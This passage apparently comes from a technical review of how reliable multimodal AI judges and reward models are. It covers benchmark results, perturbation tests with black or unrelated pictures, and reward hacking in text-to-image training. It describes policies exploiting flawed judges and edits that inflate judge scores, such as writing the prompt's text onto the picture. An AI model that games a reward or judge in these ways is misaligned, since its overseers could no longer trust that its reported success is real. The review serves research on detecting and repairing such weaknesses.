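Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how well it picks answers. They had two small models generate eight answers to each MMMU-Pro question and let six judges choose among them. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated closely with the resulting gains, at 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other. GPT-4o's choices raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 35.7% to 52.5%. But each correlation is based on only six judges, and a judge that can solve exam questions will do well on this test even if it is only average at reading images. Best-of-8 is also mild optimisation,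 with a KL divergence of at most about 1.2, and in the constructed example with the misread failure, true success was still rising at 1.9.

### Two other benchmarks

*VLRMBench* (2025) compares perception with other skills more cleanly. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 correct, step-by-step solutions to questions about images, which three doctoral students had checked. They then planted different kinds of errors in some steps, and the judge had to mark each step as sound or faulty. With other tasks added, the benchmark has 12,634 questions, and they tested 26 models.

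Two of the tasks concern hallucination. In one, the altered steps mention things that are not in the picture or leave out things that are. In the other, the steps give objects the wrong size, colour or shape. The score is a weighted F1, which combines the share of faulty steps a judge finds with the share of steps it flags that are in fact faulty, and gives extra weight to the rarer kind of step.

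| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in a step | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| Wrong number or symbol | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| Invented or omitted object | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Wrong attribute | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 37.9 | 40.8 |

Both models scored 7 to 13 points lower at catching hallucinations than at catching errors in general. They did very badly on spatial relations, although only 126 questions tested those. The tasks use the same underlying solutions, so question selection explains much less of the gap here than in *VL-RewardBench*. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better on wrong numbers and symbols than on invented objects, so the gap is not simply a difference between handling images and handling text.

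*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs on correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best models scored 72% overall. The benchmark has no hallucination category, and misread images appear mainly in two of its other categories. In visual question answering, where the answers are a word, a number or a choice, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 87.2%. In general correctness, which consists of long captions and other long answers, the best score was 63.5%.

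To judge a short answer, a model mostly has to answer the question itself, whereas with a long caption it has to find the one false claim among many true ones. The gap of almost 24 points may therefore come less from misreading the image than from difficulty checking the claims, which would fit response anchoring. People also find long answers harder to judge. Three annotators judged each one, and at first they agreed unanimously on correctness only 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told them to look for major errors and omissions.

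### Newer judges

The models in these studies are now old. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, ran GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks and compared it with older models and with their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, which has a scalar head.

| Judge | Hallucination (*VL-RewardBench*) | Reasoning (*VL-RewardBench*) | General correctness (*Multimodal RewardBench*) | Visual questions (*Multimodal RewardBench*) |
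|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 85.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 91.3 | 76.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |

Among the general models, the perception gap has hardly closed. GPT-5.2 beats GPT-4o by 6 points on reasoning and by 4 on hallucination, where it is level with the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 749 pairs, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way. On *Multimodal RewardBench*, GPT-5.2 is no better than GPT-4o in either of the categories that depend most on reading the image. Its higher overall score comes mostly from mathematics and safety.

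Results are very different for reward models trained for the task. DT2IT-MRM scores 91.3% on hallucination, and an older model, Skywork-VL Reward, scores about 80% on hallucination but only 61% on reasoning in the comparison in *Learning What Matters* (2026). Perception is apparently easier than reasoning for these models.

Some of that gain may be an artefact. The training data for DT2IT-MRM include four of the five preference datasets from which Li and colleagues drew their pairs. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), whose judge reached 75.2% overall, also used two of them. Zhang and colleagues removed the overlapping samples, but a reward model can still learn how a dataset's bad answers tend to read. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models trained on artificially inserted errors learn the patterns of the editing, and POVID, one of the benchmark's sources, makes its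 rejected answers this way. A test without the images would show how much of the 91.3% depends on them. The gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, because DT2IT-MRM also leads GPT-5.2 by 19 points on general correctness, where the pairs come from different sources.

Published scores need checking too. R1-Reward's reported accuracy on *VL-RewardBench* was 71.9%, but Zhang and colleagues found that its developers had always put the better answer first and that their code often failed to extract the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model themselves, it scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. They also point out that BaseReward's published scores are inconsistent. Its results on the three categories imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, but the published overall figure is 82.2%. The order of the answers can strongly affect a weak judge's choices. Ruan and colleagues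 found that Llama-3.2-11B preferred the better of two solutions 52.8% of the time when it came first and 8.4% when it came second.

The main test for judges of generated images is now *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 pairs in each of four areas, including text-to-image generation and image editing, and people agree with its labels more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on text-to-image pairs. *RubricRM* (2026) reports the same score for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.5% for GPT-5.4. On image editing, *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.8% for the older GPT-5. Progress has been slow here as well, but the pairs test both fidelity and taste, so the scores don't show how many of the errors are misreadings.

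### The limits of fixed test sets

Preference pairs cannot show whether a judge is too lenient, because they only test which of two answers it rates higher. A judge that would accept both the correct answer and the wrong one can still score 100%, as long as it rates the correct one slightly higher. A success detector needs a test that measures error rates separately for successes and failures.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for agents that operate computers. It has 1,019 recorded runs, each labelled by three people, and tests 27 judges, including some of the newest models. Each judge reads the agent's written reasoning and actions, sees the last five screenshots and decides whether the agent completed the task. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, but it fell to 69.7% on 284 especially hard runs, about what a judge would score by rejecting all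 of them. On these hard runs, judges missed failures that depended on reading the screen more often than failures of planning, which are visible in the agent's text. This is probably the best evidence that perception is still a weak point for recent models.

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Average accuracy hides how much judges differ in this respect:

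| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 83.3% | 98.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Doubao 2.0 Lite are almost equally accurate, but Doubao rewards more failures. If each scored 1,000 attempts by a weak policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the error rates in the table imply that Haiku would reward about 122 failures and Doubao about 265. Judging the whole set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents a run. Developers who need millions of verdicts will therefore be drawn to cheap judges, many of which are very lenient.

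An average also doesn't show whether errors repeat. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts. But the best judges also tended to fail on the same runs, so a majority vote among the top three gained only about a point over the best one alone. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of the runs, but the votes didn't show which one.

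A benchmark's choice of test cases can make shared errors look more or less common than they are. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs that several models all got wrong, so their benchmark heavily overrepresents shared errors. Hu and colleagues, working with generated images, had nine models judge each pair in both orders and dropped it as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, whether or not they were correct. If all nine models misread an image in the same way, this rule would remove the pair before any person saw it, although a policy could learn to exploit such a consistent misreading.

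The most serious limitation is that the outputs in these benchmarks come from ordinary models answering ordinary requests and were not optimized to score well with the judge. A fixed test set can therefore measure a judge's accuracy at the start of training, but not a later fall like the one in the constructed example. Even the starting figure may be too high for GRPO, which compares several outputs from one policy. Hu and colleagues found that judges' agreement with people was up to 12 points lower when both outputs came from the same model than when they came from different models.

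## Perturbation experiments: whether judges use the image

If the better answer in a pair is usually the more fluent one, a judge can choose it without using the image, and its benchmark accuracy won't reveal this. In a perturbation experiment, the judge scores an answer about an image, the experimenters change one thing in the image or the answer while holding everything else fixed, and the judge scores it again. The score should fall if they removed the evidence for the answer and stay the same if they only brightened the image.

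Perturbation experiments need both changes that should affect the score and changes that should not. A judge that ignores pictures gives the same score when a picture is brightened, so a stability test alone makes it look reliable. An erratic judge often lowers its score when the picture is removed, but it also lowers scores at other times, so a removal test alone can't show that it uses the picture.

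### Black pictures and wrong pictures

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on 1,804 samples, using nine types of change with about 200 samples for each. A typical sample has a picture, a question and an answer, and the judge writes feedback before giving a score from 1 to 10. The pictures come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, tables, app screens and medical scans.

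Five of the changes should lower the score. For these, Lee and colleagues define Bias-Deviation (BD):

$$\mathrm{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right]$$

Here $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ the score after the change. The lowest possible score is 1, so $y-1$ is the largest possible fall. A BD of 1 means every score dropped to the minimum, and a BD of 0 means none dropped. The other four changes should not affect the score. For these, Bias-Conformity (BC) is one minus the size of the score's movement as a share of the largest possible movement, so a BC of 1 means no score moved.

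| Change | Score should | Measure | Average over judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture instead of the real one | fall | BD | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | fall | BD | 0.317 |
| Black picture and question deleted | fall | BD | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | fall | BD | 0.976 |
| Unrelated picture | fall | BD | 0.516 |
| Caption of the picture added to the question | stay | BC | 0.856 |
| Unrelated picture added to a text-only task | stay | BC | 0.905 |
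| Changes of angle, colour or sharpness | stay | BC | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword written on the picture | stay | BC | 0.874 |

Judges almost always penalise an answer to a different question, which they can detect from the text alone. They do much worse when the mismatch involves the picture. But the figure of 0.835 probably understates their performance, because each of those pictures received one geometric change, sometimes a mirror flip. A flip makes "the cup on the left" false, so a judge that reads the picture should lower its score.

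The averages hide large differences between models. The next table converts BD into points, assuming an original score of 10.

| Judge | BD, black picture | 10 becomes | BD, unrelated picture | 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 9.6 | 0.160 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 8.3 | 0.296 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 0.680 | 3.9 | 0.959 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 1.8 | 0.955 | 1.4 |

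GPT-5.1 takes off less than two points when the image is black and less than three when it is replaced with an unrelated one. Its BD for an unrelated question is 1.0, so it can give the minimum score. Claude Opus 4.5 catches a wrong image nearly every time but is more lenient when the image is missing. Gemini 3 Pro penalises both. The converted scores are averages, so GPT-5.1's 0.192 could also mean that about a fifth of its scores dropped to 1 and the rest didn't change.

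Very low BD values may be pure noise. BD counts drops in score but ignores rises, so a judge whose scores vary between runs gets a positive BD even if the picture makes no difference. GPT-4.1 mini's scores have a variance of about 0.5 between runs. If a typical score is 8 and the variation is roughly normal, chance alone would produce a BD of about 0.06. Lee and colleagues measured only 0.049, so replacing the picture with a black one apparently made no difference to this judge's scores.

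General ability doesn't explain the pattern. The three stronger models in the table all came out in late 2025, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the way a company trains its models matters more. Extended reasoning before the verdict usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.539 to 0.680 on black pictures, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary one (0.177 against 0.336). Larger models didn't always do better either. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained for judging, had a BD of only 0.147 on black pictures, compared with 0.238 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The 72-billion-parameter model was also the most stable of the judges when Lee and colleagues altered colours and angles or wrote on the picture, perhaps partly because it made so little use of the picture.

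### Does a correct answer deserve its score anyway?

One objection to the black-picture test is that a correct answer is still correct without the picture, so a judge that can work out the answer from the question need not score it lower.

Lee and colleagues tried to rule this out when they built the samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions for each picture, and 12 human reviewers chose the best one, rejecting any question that a person could answer without the picture. Some of those questions still got through. One published sample asks whether a large logistics building is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panels. The sample's answer is metal because warehouses usually have it, which a person could guess without the picture. Another asks what type of angle a triangle would have if one side were the diameter of a circle, which requires only knowledge of geometry. For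 samples like these, a high score without the picture is reasonable.

Another possible explanation is that the judges had no way to abstain. Lee and colleagues therefore reran three judges with the option of answering "N/A". GPT-5 mini used it on 8.8% of the black-picture samples, and on the rest its BD hardly changed, from 0.111 to 0.123. When both the question and the picture were missing, it answered "N/A" 87.3% of the time, so it evidently could abstain but rarely did when only the picture was missing.

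The written feedback is more revealing. One question asks for the sum of the numbers along a spiral, with the total resetting to zero after every 5. The answer says 6, because the last three numbers are 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.1 gave this answer 10 out of 10 when the image was entirely black, and its feedback cited "the spiral in the image" as confirmation. The question doesn't give those numbers, so GPT-5.1 took them from the answer and claimed that the image confirmed them, which is perceptual hallucination in the strict sense.

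A judge without a picture might still give a 7 as its best guess because most answers it sees are good. That would be a sensible forecast, but as a reward it would go to any plausible answer, true or false. The unrelated-picture test avoids this problem better because the judge has evidence that something is wrong. In one sample, a question about a budget document was paired with a picture of elephants. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B wrote that the image was unrelated to the task, then added that this did not affect the task's completion and praised the calculation. It had identified the picture correctly, so better image recognition wouldn't have changed the verdict.

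Lee and colleagues tried to correct this with two prompts. In the first, they told the judge to verify the question, the picture and the answer. In the second, they told it to break the task into criteria, inspect each input in turn and only then combine the findings. The second prompt raised GPT-5 mini's BD from 0.111 to 0.372 on black pictures and from 0.183 to 0.399 on unrelated ones. This is a large improvement, but a 10 would still fall only to 6.7 on a black picture. The same prompt lowered the BD for unrelated questions from 0.995 to 0.852 and average stability under harmless changes from 0.916 to 0.889. The simpler prompt made LLaVA-Critic-7B less reliable overall.

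### Misperception and response anchoring

The elephant example suggests that a judge can perceive an image correctly and still misjudge an answer about it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by keeping the image fixed and changing the answer. Each comparison pairs a correct answer with a copy that has the same style and line of reasoning but false visual details, such as a different colour, count or position. The judge errs if it scores the false copy at least as high as the correct answer.

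They also asked the judge the visual question directly, without showing it an answer. They counted the error as misperception if the judge got this wrong too, and as response anchoring if it answered correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer.

| Judge | Correct | Misperception | Response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
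| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Slightly more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors are cases of response anchoring. The share is 60% for Flex-Judge-VL-7B, whose developers used only text examples to teach it to judge. A judge with perfect vision might therefore still make many of these errors.

The split is less certain than the totals because a model that cannot detect the relevant detail may still answer the direct question correctly by chance, and its error then counts as anchoring. If every question had two equally likely answers, wrong guesses in 14.0% of cases would imply correct guesses in another 14.0%, leaving only 2.4% for true anchoring. Correct guesses are much less likely on questions about counts or text, so the true anchoring rate is probably well above 2.4%, but 16.4% is best read as an upper estimate.

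The false answer may also change what the judge reports seeing. In one example from Park and colleagues, the question asks for the number of hospital beds per 1,000 people in Russia, and a human rater gave the answer, 8.2, a score of 1 out of 5. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking gave it full marks and wrote that the bar for Russia stood at 8.2. After Park and colleagues trained it, the same model found bars for Brazil, China, South Africa and India, but none for Russia. In another example, a judge said several times that it would count the green particles in two flasks, and each time it gave the answer's figures, nine and seven. Such a verdict looks like perceptual hallucination, but the model might have counted correctly if it hadn't read the answer first. The only way to find out is to ask it the direct question separately. This is also a reason to have a judge describe the picture before it sees the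 answer.

When Park and colleagues introduced errors into both the visual details and the reasoning of an answer, the untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped by over 10 percentage points when only the visual details were wrong. The judges could evidently reject an answer for its faulty reasoning without relying on the picture.

### Training a judge on graded errors

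Park and colleagues built their repair using the same kind of editing. They started with a dataset of preferred and rejected answers and kept the preferred ones that matched the known solution. A strong model then listed a few visual facts that each answer needed but the question didn't mention. It used these to write two false versions of the answer, both with some of the visual facts changed. The first keeps the logic, and the second also breaks it. An automatic check discarded any version that still reached the right final answer. The set has about 3,000 triplets.

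The judge scores all three answers, and its own reward depends on the order of the scores:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

The target order is the correct answer, then the one with false visual details, then the one with both faults. A perfect ranking scores 1, one misplaced pair scores 2/3, two score 1/3, and a complete reversal or an output in the wrong format scores 0. GRPO then makes the judge's higher-scoring verdicts more probable, as it would for any other policy.

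This reward does not penalize perception errors especially heavily. A judge that ranks the visually false answer above the correct one, but puts the worst answer last, still receives 2/3. It would receive the same reward for confusing the two bad answers, an error that matters far less if the judge later serves as a reward model.

Still, total errors fell from 23.5% for Flex-Judge-VL-7B to 14.3% for the trained version, Perception-Judge-Flex-7B. Response anchoring accounts for 6.5 points of the fall and misperception for 2.7. The larger drop in anchoring makes sense, because the training rewards the judge for basing its judgments on what it perceives and doesn't add much visual skill. Park and colleagues report that the judge still fails on subtle details and on scenes that require understanding three-dimensional structure.

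In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples, Park and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.404 before training, 0.454 after training on ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 with pairs taken from the triplets and 0.476 with the full ranking reward. Ordinary pairs, without the triplets, therefore produced about 70% of the gain achieved with the full reward. Agreement with people on which of two ordinary answers is better rose only from 62.3% to 64.8%, excluding ties. The comparison doesn't cover visual errors, for which the triplets may matter more.

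The test and the training data both contain false answers that a language model wrote by editing correct ones, so the judge may have learned partly to recognise traces of editing.

### Reward models that barely need the picture

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from that of *VL-RewardBench*) shows how strong such traces can be. The researchers trained scalar-head reward models on each of three sets of preference pairs, with and without pictures, and tested them on new samples from the same set. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers. In POVID, the rejected answers were made by adding hallucinations to correct ones.

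| Pictures in training | Pictures in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the pictures altogether lowers performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points, so the text alone is almost enough to predict the preferred answer. The last row is better evidence of what an ordinary reward model learns, because that model had pictures throughout training and still loses only 2.8 points on average when they are removed.

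POVID is the extreme case. Its added hallucinations often mention details unrelated to the question, so a reward model can learn to penalize irrelevant detail without checking whether it is true. Length explains only a small part of the problem. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred answer was longer exactly half the time, the text-only models did only slightly worse. These results strengthen the doubts about high hallucination scores on *VL-RewardBench*, which drew some of its pairs from POVID.

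The shortcuts fail on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two sets it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID went from 100% on its own test set to 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Ignoring the images doesn't explain the whole drop, since the three sets also differ in who chose the better answer and how.

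To isolate the effect, they split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model got right and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of the pairs in that group may be harder or have doubtful labels, which would lower any model's accuracy. But a gap that large suggests the two models make many of their decisions in the same way.

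The repair makes use of the text-only model's failures. Two copies of the reward model train side by side, one with pictures and one without, and each pair in the training data gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

where the two losses are the Bradley-Terry losses of the text-only copy and the full copy. The full copy's loss on the pair is then multiplied by $w$. Suppose the full copy is undecided, with a loss of 0.69. If the text-only copy already scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.16. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.75. The pair that the text cannot solve thus counts almost five times as much. After training, developers discard the text-only copy, so the finished reward model costs no more to run.

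Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. That is a good trade for a reward model, because the answers it scores while training another model will become less and less like the data it was trained on. The method also improved models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, by a smaller 6.4 and 6.8 points.

Li and colleagues then had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to questions about pictures, and GPT-4o graded the choices. Selection by the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V lowered the policy's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, from 43.4 to 39.9. With reweighting, the score was 44.5. The gains were smaller for models trained on VLFeedback, which had fewer shortcuts to begin with. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of pictures, so small differences in these results mean little.

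*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model without human preferences. A small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model learns to prefer real captions to altered captions of the same picture. One version was trained on edits that CLIP could detect and another on edits it could not, and the two reached similar benchmark accuracy. It is therefore hard to tell from accuracy alone which visual differences a reward model has learned to detect.

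### Edits that raise the score of a generated picture

Judges of image generators score the picture itself. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether changes to a picture could raise its score without making it match the prompt better. They generated 500 pictures of people, animals, indoor and outdoor scenes and illustrations, deliberately including many that matched their prompts poorly, and had people score them. They then applied eight kinds of edit, such as brightening the picture, adding a black border, drawing boxes around objects or writing words on it, and compared the scores from eight judges.

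Writing the prompt's text on the picture had the most consistent effect, raising the average score from every judge in every category. The increase was 4 to 7% for GPT-4.1 and 8 to 44% for GPT-4o. Scores from the older LLaVA-1.5-13B more than doubled in two categories. Drawing boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 but lowered the scores from some other judges.

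The evidence that subtler edits raise scores is weaker. Hwang and colleagues count an edit as successful if the average score for a category rises by any amount, which would happen about half the time even if the edit had no effect. GPT-4o-mini gave higher averages in 22 of 34 combinations of edit and category, which could plausibly be chance. The effects of text and boxes are too large to be explained by chance.

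These errors are not necessarily hallucinations, because the judge may correctly read words that are on the picture and then wrongly treat them as evidence that the picture shows what they describe. The problem remains when the judge compares two pictures directly. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, editing one set of pictures reversed which set won more often in four of the five categories. Telling the judge to disregard superficial changes hardly helped. Black borders raised its scores by 10.4% under the standard prompt, 10.1% with that instruction and 7.4% when it reasoned step by step.

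*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) compared existing specialised reward models on human preferences and on visual understanding, and none of those trained on human preferences was strong at both.

### From a changed score to a changed policy

None of these four studies used a judge to train a policy, and the score changes they report don't directly measure harm during training. When a policy learns to answer questions about pictures, all the answers in a GRPO group concern the same picture. A judge that uses the picture when it has one, but accepts the answer when it doesn't, would do badly on black pictures and yet might do no harm in training. A judge that always penalises a missing picture may still overlook a wrong count when the picture is present.

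The comparisons by Park and colleagues are more relevant here because they hold the picture fixed and vary the answer, but they count ties as errors. If a correct and a false answer get the same score, GRPO gives both the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the false one.

In image generation, the prompt is fixed and the pictures vary, so the edits by Hwang and colleagues resemble differences that could arise within a group. Even a 4% increase can matter, because GRPO can reinforce a small difference in score as strongly as a large one. A tiny bonus for brightness could decide which of four equally faithful pictures GRPO reinforces.

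Whether a policy exploits a flaw also depends on how often it triggers the flaw by chance, as the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues showed. Perturbation experiments can measure how much extra reward a flaw brings, but not how often a policy would trigger it, because the experimenters insert the trigger themselves. Image generators often vary brightness, but they may almost never write the whole prompt across a picture. The flaw that brings more reward could therefore be the less dangerous one, at least early in training.

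It is similarly uncertain whether the repaired judges would stay reliable when used to train a policy. Perception-Judge learned from errors that a language model wrote on request, and the reweighted reward models learned from fixed datasets. Training would push the policy toward whatever errors the judges still miss, and these may be quite different from the errors in the judges' own training data.

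A policy can also fail to learn from pictures when the reward is correct. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) adapts the black-picture test to training. The researchers trained one policy on real images and another on grey canvases, with the same prompts and the same reward. On a task that required the image, the policy trained on real images gained 0.305 to 0.330 and the other gained almost nothing. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, training without images had recovered much of the gain. The researchers also trained a policy on the real images with a caption of each one in the prompt, which made the answer available from the text. Its accuracy reward reached 0.97 to 0.99, but it did not acquire the visual skill.

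## Training runs in image generation

Perturbation experiments can measure a judge's flaws, but only a training run shows which ones a generator learns to exploit. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open image generator Janus-Pro against four rewards and tracked eight automatic measures of its pictures.

### One generator, four rewards

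The first reward was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. It responds mainly to visual appeal. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

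| Training reward | Measures that rose | Measures that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | object detection, match to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality |
| ORM | match to the prompt | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | moderate, steadier gains | fewer clear losses |

Three broader measures (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently under any reward. In the HPS run, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

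The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training with HPS led to vivid, over-saturated colours, and adding the detector didn't prevent this. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues also found malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

They describe these malformations as a way of exploiting the rewards, but their measurements support a weaker claim, that the generator probably made malformed objects all along and the rewards did little to discourage them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model grades how faithful pictures are to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training, 0.757 after training with HPS, 0.756 with ORM and 0.783 with the detector.

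### Can the rewards tell a malformed picture from a clean one?

To test this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair came from a single prompt, and people had labelled one picture clean and the other malformed. A reward scored 1 for rating the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating the malformed one higher.

| Reward | Clean preferred | Tie | Malformed preferred | Accuracy |
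|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance, given a sampling error of about 3.5 points. ORM's accuracy was similar, at 56%, but it tied on 149 pairs and was right on 74% of the rest. In training, ORM would usually give the generator no signal about malformations, while HPS would often reward them.

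HPS had done much better on another benchmark, MJ-Bench. Zhou and colleagues report that a version of HPS chose the better picture in 93.5% of MJ-Bench's artifact pairs, excluding ties. Hong and colleagues drew their pairs from model-generated pictures with structural faults, and a reward model that detects one kind of damage may miss another. A developer who relied on the MJ-Bench result would have expected HPS to discourage malformed limbs.

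### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It uses an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a judge and refines the question put to it without changing the model's weights. The researchers started with about 200 labelled pictures and a simple question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, the judge answers the question for the pictures, and a language model uses a sample of the wrong answers to write revised versions of the question. The program keeps the versions that lead the judge to put the most probability on the correct labels. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic style.

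The reward is the probability of "no", after rescaling so that "yes" and "no" add up to one:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

Its 80% accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 pairs were separate from the pictures they used to choose the wording. They also don't report how well the first question worked, so it isn't clear how much the optimisation helped.

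They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. GPT-4o graded the pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world.

| Generator and reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, before training | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| with HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| with HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
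| Janus-Pro-7B, before training | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| with HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| with HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

ArtifactReward greatly improved realism in both generators. It lowered aesthetics substantially only in runs that included HPS. In the other runs, the largest drop was about 0.01. When the smaller generator trained with the detector, adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.4100 to 0.5550 and aesthetics from 0.4395 to 0.5065. The drop in aesthetics is therefore probably due mainly to the loss of the saturated colours that HPS encourages, which GPT-4o apparently also rates highly.

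The larger generator provides better evidence of reward hacking. Training with HPS raised the 1-billion-parameter model's grades for aesthetics, realism and consistency, but almost any training could have improved that model a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training with HPS raised aesthetics but lowered realism and consistency.

No people graded the final pictures. Hong and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, two fine-tuned judges on another benchmark, and the EvalAlign model. All three evaluations mostly favour ArtifactReward, but they may miss the same faults as the reward models. ArtifactReward also preferred the malformed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a longer training run could lead a generator to produce more of the faults that ArtifactReward misses.

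### Missed perception or taste?

The over-saturated pictures reflect human taste. HPS rewards vivid colour because it was trained on the choices of people who often preferred vivid pictures, and nothing suggests that it misidentifies colours. Taste also explains two changes reported in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), where a generator drifted towards anime and added people to scenes that didn't call for them. The reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. In long runs, scores from PickScore, which wasn't used in training, stalled or fell.

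The scenes are plain for a different reason. Neither the detector nor ORM measures variety or atmosphere, so the generator is not penalized for leaving them out, and more accurate perception in either model would not change that.

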